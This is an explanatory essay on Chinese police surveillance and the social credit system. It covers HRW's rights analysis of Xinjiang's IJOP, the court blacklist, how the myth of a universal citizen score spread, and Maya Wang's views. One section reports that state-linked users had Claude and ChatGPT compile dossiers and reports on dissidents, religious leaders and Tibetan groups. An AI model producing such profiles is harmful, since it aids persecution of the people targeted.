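Human Rights Watch judges the police systems by a test based on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty that China signed in 1998 but never ratified. Under this test, a state may collect, keep and use personal data only if a clear and public law allows it and the state needs the data for a legitimate aim, such as public safety, that it cannot achieve in a less intrusive way. The intrusion must also be proportionate to the aim, and an independent body must authorise and oversee it.

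HRW argues that IJOP does not meet even China's own legal standards. Police need a warrant to search a suspect's phone, but interviewees described officers taking phones at roadside stops without a warrant. No Chinese law limits how long citizens may stay abroad, but IJOP flags people for staying too long.

The government's main defence is that Xinjiang faces terrorism. Deadly attacks had occurred, including the bombing of an Ürümqi market in 2014, and preventing more is a legitimate aim. Officials might add that they must collect data on everyone because they cannot know in advance who is dangerous, but that reasoning would justify collecting anything at all. This is why the test includes whether a less intrusive method would work. Xinjiang police had publicised two ordinary crimes that IJOP helped to solve, one involving a petty thief and the other an unlawful financial transaction, but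 neither comes close to justifying a record of every household's electricity use.

The court blacklist does better on lawfulness because the court publishes its rules and acts on a specific default. It does less well on proportionality, as Li's case showed.

When HRW published these reports, China had no general data protection law. The Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021 and applies to state bodies too, but they need not notify people when doing so would hinder their official duties, an exception that police can easily invoke.

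### AI in Chinese policing by 2026

Police continue to buy such systems. In June 2026, police in Pudong, a district of Shanghai, invited bids for a "digital early-warning and control system". Shanghai police have also invited bids for an internal messaging service that must work with large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots.

Evidence also suggests that security officials have used AI on particular targets. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) summarises a September 2026 disclosure by the American AI company Anthropic that people in China with links to the police and state security had used its model, Claude, against organisers of commemorations of the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. In a suspected state-aligned intelligence operation between December 2025 and August 2026, users had Claude write dossiers and daily situation reports on religious leaders,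 Tibetan groups and others. OpenAI had earlier reported that a person associated with Chinese law enforcement used its chatbot, ChatGPT, to edit reports on operations against dissidents.

These cases relate to one of the weaknesses HRW found in 2017, that few officers could analyse the data they held. A language model can do much of that analysis for them, including turning scattered posts and records into a profile. It cannot make other agencies share their records, and if an officer has entered false information to finish a form, the model may repeat it in a more convincing report.

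## The claim that every citizen has a score, and Wang's view of the hype

Wang's Wall Street Journal op-ed on Li Xiaolin and Liu Hu also briefly describes a government plan much larger than the court blacklist. She wrote that the government wants to create a "problem-free society" by "rating citizens on a range of behaviors from shopping habits to online speech", and that people with low scores "will face obstacles" when they apply for government jobs or try to get their children into the schools they want.

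The passage comes between Li's failed attempt to buy a ticket and Wang's description of the blacklist, which she calls "part of this scheme". Li had no score, because the court either lists a person or does not, but a reader could easily conclude from this placement that he had a low one.

### The passage against the record

China has no national score for individuals. Daum found no mention of one in the 2014 plan or any other high-level legal document on social credit. MERICS agrees that an all-encompassing score was never part of the plan, and said in 2022 that there would not be one.

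Two months after the op-ed, the government adviser Hu Naihong said the central government had not yet assigned scores to citizens, but there would eventually be a financial credit score. Pak (2018) reported this in *Inside China's "social credit" system, which blacklists citizens* for Marketplace, an American radio programme. Hu also defended looking beyond unpaid debts, arguing that people may show in daily life that they "don't like to follow rules" long before they default.

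Each part of Wang's passage matches something real. Shopping habits counted in Sesame Credit, Ant's private, opt-in score. Its technology director said that someone who often buys nappies is probably a parent and therefore more likely to be responsible. The claim about online speech has a firmer basis in government policy, because the 2014 plan provides for evaluating people's conduct on the internet and recording their credit rank. The obstacles were also real, since people on the court blacklist could not join the civil service or send their children to expensive private schools, but they faced those bans because a court had listed them. Wang presented a company's data, a provision in a plan and a court's penalties as one system, but nobody was running such a system.

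She wrote partly in the future tense, and she added that it was unclear who would run the system, whether people could dispute their scores, or whether it was legal. The passage was wrong about what the government had built, but it was a reasonable guess about where policy was heading in late 2017, when cities were already handing out points.

The local scoring pilots come closest to what she described. Daum counts a few dozen and says that residents lose points for breaking legal obligations, but that the consequences are trivial compared with the penalties the law already imposes. For a drunk driver, for example, the criminal conviction is worse than the lower score. He writes that even the best-known schemes affect jobs and schooling so little that most citizens have never heard of them.

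Daum's account fits the way residents lose points better than the way they gain them. In Suzhou, a city near Shanghai, residents start with 100 points out of a possible 200. Police there said in 2016 that the top-rated resident had 134, after giving more than a litre of blood and volunteering for over 500 hours, according to Newsweek's *'Black Mirror' in China?* (2018). The law requires neither. The rewards in Suzhou included cheaper public transport and a place at the front of hospital queues. The city's authorities also talked of penalising people who missed restaurant bookings or cheated in video games. MERICS reports that by 2022 the authorities had discontinued or limited the pilots that steered behaviour beyond what the law requires.

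### How the belief in a universal score spread

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns for constitutional rights in the United States, published an influential early version of this claim on 5 October 2015. In *China's Nightmarish Citizen Scores Are a Warning For Americans*, Stanley (2015) wrote that everybody in China had a score between 350 and 950, tied to the national identity card, and that the scheme would become compulsory by 2020. According to Stanley, Alibaba and Tencent, another large technology company, ran the scheme, and a person's score would fall if they or their friends posted political opinions without permission.

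The range of 350 to 950 comes from Sesame Credit, while the 2020 date is the government's target for its own programme. Stanley had merged the two and added political penalties, based on one commentary and what he called "the little other reporting" he had seen. Three days later he added an update saying that readers had questioned the source and that he wished he had been more explicit about not knowing whether it was accurate.

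Other outlets repeated the claims. The Washington Examiner reproduced Stanley's description of the score, and The Week said that Tencent and Alibaba would run the system. *Social Credit Scores in a Low-Trust Society* summarises an Asia Society event where speakers complained that Western reporting had conflated the government and commercial schemes "over and over again" since 2015.

Later reports relied less on Sesame Credit and more on what Chinese authorities were doing, but they still referred to a score. Fortune (2016) relayed a Wall Street Journal report about Hangzhou, one of more than 30 areas where local governments were starting to compile data on residents. It described a system that "ranks citizens" and compared it to the television series *Black Mirror*, which has an episode about a society where people constantly rate each other. In March 2018, Fortune reported that China would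 take away the travel privileges of people "with low scores", but the bans applied to people on blacklists.

Real blacklist cases made the claim that every citizen has a score more believable. Newsweek opened its article with Liu Hu's rejected flight bookings, then attributed them to a scheme to rank all 1.4 billion citizens. Li's refused credit card could be misread the same way, since a bank's refusal looks like the result of a bad score. Li told Pak that the bank still listed him as blacklisted after the court had removed his name, and that it updated its records the day after he worked this out. The bank's outdated record is probably the second list that Wang left unidentified.

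In October 2018 Vice-President Mike Pence set out the Trump administration's case against China in a speech to the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. In *On the Administration's Policy toward China*, Pence (2018) said that Beijing aimed by 2020 to have "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life". He called it the "Social Credit Score", although it is a programme of records and lists, not a number.

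Some academic writing described the plan more accurately but could still be read the same way. *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, in the Journal of Democracy, describes officials working on a system to assess every Chinese citizen's conduct. The 2014 plan does include a credit record for everyone, but a record of debts paid and rules broken is much narrower than an assessment of how someone lives.

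### Daum's objection to the exaggeration

Daum worries mainly about how these stories affect the countries where people read them. Debates about surveillance often treat China as the extreme case, so when writers exaggerate what China does, anything milder can "seem acceptable by comparison". People looking out for an all-seeing algorithm may then overlook subtler and more comfortable forms of control by companies and governments at home.

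He also thinks the exaggeration hides what is wrong in China. If social credit mostly enforces existing laws, critics have to decide whether the problem is the enforcement or the laws themselves, such as those that restrict speech. Arguing about an imaginary score lets them avoid that question. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice similarly argues that the caricature distracts from the real system's dangers.

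Stanley had hoped for the opposite effect. During the Cold War, he wrote, Americans could reject surveillance by pointing to the Soviet Union, and he wanted the Chinese system to serve as a new example of what to avoid. He warned that American agencies and companies could move in the same direction. An extreme example may well alarm people into defending their privacy, and neither he nor Daum offers evidence on which reaction is more common. But the example has to be true, because anyone opposed to stronger privacy law could use an error against him. Stanley wrote that China had made many of the ACLU's warnings "no longer theoretical", but the system he described did not exist.

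*The Global Age of Algorithm*, an article in the Made in China Journal, similarly criticizes reports that treat social credit as something only the Chinese Communist Party could have devised. It asks whether the system also reflects a wider wish to put transparency and accountability ahead of privacy.

Social credit can do harm even though the universal citizen score is a myth. *From Datafication to Data State* (2021) argues that the system increases social control by helping the state monitor and evaluate people through data. This is compatible with most of what Daum says, because a government can gain power over people by linking its records without giving each person a score.

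### What Wang said about social credit and surveillance after the op-ed

People can exaggerate Chinese surveillance by believing that the government scores every citizen, or that its surveillance technology works as well as the police and their suppliers advertise. Wang has often challenged the advertised claims about the technology. She helped spread the belief in a score, and later stopped mentioning one.

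Wang's comments in early 2018 were mostly alarmed. In February she told Marketplace that social credit "gives a very powerful weapon to officials" in a country where citizens have little power against the government. In her April article on Cambridge Analytica, she repeated the op-ed's passage about rating citizens but wrote that people with low scores "could" face obstacles, instead of "will".

That spring she also told Newsweek that social credit was "an evolving system of total control" and predicted further abuses as it took shape. But she doubted that a national system would be ready in the next few years, and thought the government's vision was "more ambitious than what they will end up with". Her statements are consistent if "total control" refers to what the government wanted, though the phrase quoted alone sounds like a description of a system that already worked.

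She expanded on this doubt in *China's Bumbling Police State* in December 2018, writing that China's mass surveillance was "more fearsome in theory than in practice". She quoted a researcher working for the Chinese police who complained of "so much more speculation than actual application" of big data. The basic data were unreliable and incomplete, and different companies had built systems that did not work together. People also evaded the controls, for instance by travelling on documents other than their identity cards.

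In her best example, a woman in Xinjiang was supposed to be under house arrest, watched by officials. They photographed her doing various things around the house, went home, and later sent the pictures to their superiors as if they had taken them on different days. Surveillance on this scale also needs a great deal of labour. In one Xinjiang programme, 1.1 million officials had to monitor a population of 13 million Muslims by staying in their homes, and local officials reported working from early morning until midnight to keep supplying data.

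Wang still warned that China was moving in "an ominous direction". She argued that, because of the weaknesses, governments and companies still had time to act, for example by stopping sales of surveillance technology to Chinese police. She mentioned social credit only as a system that restricts people who, in the state's view, have behaved badly, and did not discuss whether it gave them scores.

Eight months later she and Kenneth Roth published *Data Leviathan*, which describes social credit without any single score. They wrote that the details vary from place to place, but the local versions all tie a person's reliability to things people want, such as a residence permit in an attractive city or a seat on a plane. Some of the behaviour social credit measured might seem fairly harmless, they wrote, but "it would take little to add political criteria". They expected the desire for such benefits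 to keep most people in line without the threat of detention.

That last claim is doubtful for the local pilots. If most residents have never heard of their city's scheme, as Daum reports, it can hardly influence what they do. The claim is more plausible for the court blacklist, which the courts publicise widely and which has pushed some debtors to pay. The point about political criteria is better supported, since officials in Inner Mongolia later threatened to blacklist parents protesting over the language of teaching.

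Wang's statements did not grow steadily calmer over time. In *The robots are watching us*, Wang (2020) warned that China's model of social control "may become the future for much of humanity". The essay is about Xinjiang and does not discuss social credit. But she also noted in it that attempts to find suspects by scanning the general public had produced disappointing results.

The British news site Express.co.uk quoted Wang using even stronger language. In its undated article *China threat*, she speaks of a "terrifying form of totalitarianism" and of the Communist Party's goal of a "perfect Orwellian state". The article quotes her only in fragments and describes social credit as something used in Xinjiang, confusing it with the police systems there. Wang may well have been talking about those systems, so the quotations are poor evidence of her opinion of social credit.

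By 2021 social credit had almost disappeared from her argument. Her Foreign Affairs article, *China's Techno-Authoritarianism Has Gone Global*, does not use the phrase "social credit", and mentions "denying blacklisted people access to services" as one of several ways the Chinese government pushes people towards approved behaviour. Much of the article is about the United States, which she accuses of practising mass surveillance while its technology companies exploit people's data. She writes that the contest between the two countries' technologies looks like "evil versus evil" to much of the world, and that Washington should begin by reforming its own surveillance laws.

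Wang comes close to Daum's concern here, because she does not treat China's conduct as an excuse for anyone else's. But Daum wants a more accurate picture of China so that people take surveillance at home seriously, while Wang gives a severe account of China and demands reform at home as well.

Wang explained how her alarm and her scepticism fit together in an interview with the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an American watchdog group. The interview, *China's Surveillance State*, dates from about 2022, since she describes a police app from around 2017 as five years old. She said Chinese companies advertise software that predicts crime from patterns of behaviour and relationships. In practice, officers collect data carelessly, police complain that they cannot combine it, and some systems go unused. Whether or not the systems achieve their goals, she said, the police may still act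 on them, and "either way, these are abusive systems".

She reasons that accuracy matters less when nobody can hold the police to account. A program that treats a beard as a sign of danger is useless for finding terrorists, but the man it flags still goes to prison because no independent court will examine the claim against him. The blacklist cases show a milder version of this problem. The booking system correctly matched Li's identity number to the court's list, but this didn't help him because his dispute was with the court.

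Wang also told POGO that Chinese police draw ideas from American and British policing, and that the greatest danger in any country comes from combining data from many sources. Facial recognition cameras are only one such source. On this view, a system that works badly in China should not reassure Americans, who still had no federal privacy law.

Wang does not complain about Western coverage of social credit in any of these texts. She comes closest in NüVoices' *A Conversation with Maya Wang* (2025), a podcast interview in which she says that "big American media" often approached her after she began working on surveillance. She attributes their interest to fear in the United States, and thinks growing authoritarianism there has partly justified that fear. This is nearly the opposite of saying that journalists exaggerated. Daum and others criticize the score myth, and Wang's doubts about police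 technology are no reason to attribute that criticism to her.

### The 2020 deadline and what followed

In the op-ed, Wang repeated the government's timetable, which said social credit would be "fully implemented in 2020". Her comment to Newsweek a few months later was a more accurate forecast. The 2014 plan's targets for 2020 covered laws, credit records, and rewards and punishments.

The government did not release a draft national law on social credit until November 2022, almost two years after its deadline for laws. Writing in MIT Technology Review, Zeyi Yang used the draft to correct the belief abroad that technologies automatically score every citizen.

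According to MERICS, government bodies were building digital files on how well people and companies complied with the law, but in 2022 they still had trouble sharing data across regions and levels of government. The punishments were the most advanced part of the system, largely because the court blacklist had been running since 2013 and did not depend on the rest. The Wire China (2023) concluded that social credit had matched neither the Western interpretation of it nor Beijing's original goals. Fan Liang, a social scientist at Duke Kunshan University, told the magazine that people in the West had imagined a centralised system that constantly monitored everyone.

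In March 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued 23 further measures to improve the system, more than four years after it was supposed to be in place. The national rules that followed, up to 2026, specify what may go into public credit records, which penalties agencies may attach to them, and how people can clear their names. They regulate records and lists but do not create a personal score.

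Wang ended the op-ed with a second prediction, that "more abuses will come" as the system neared completion. Events over the next few years partly support her. The blacklist kept growing until at least 2019, and in December 2020 the State Council itself warned officials against misusing penalties. National rules then became tighter, and the number of people on the court blacklist fell in both 2024 and 2025. This record suggests that the system's unfinished state was itself a danger, because local officials could invent penalties before national rules set limits.
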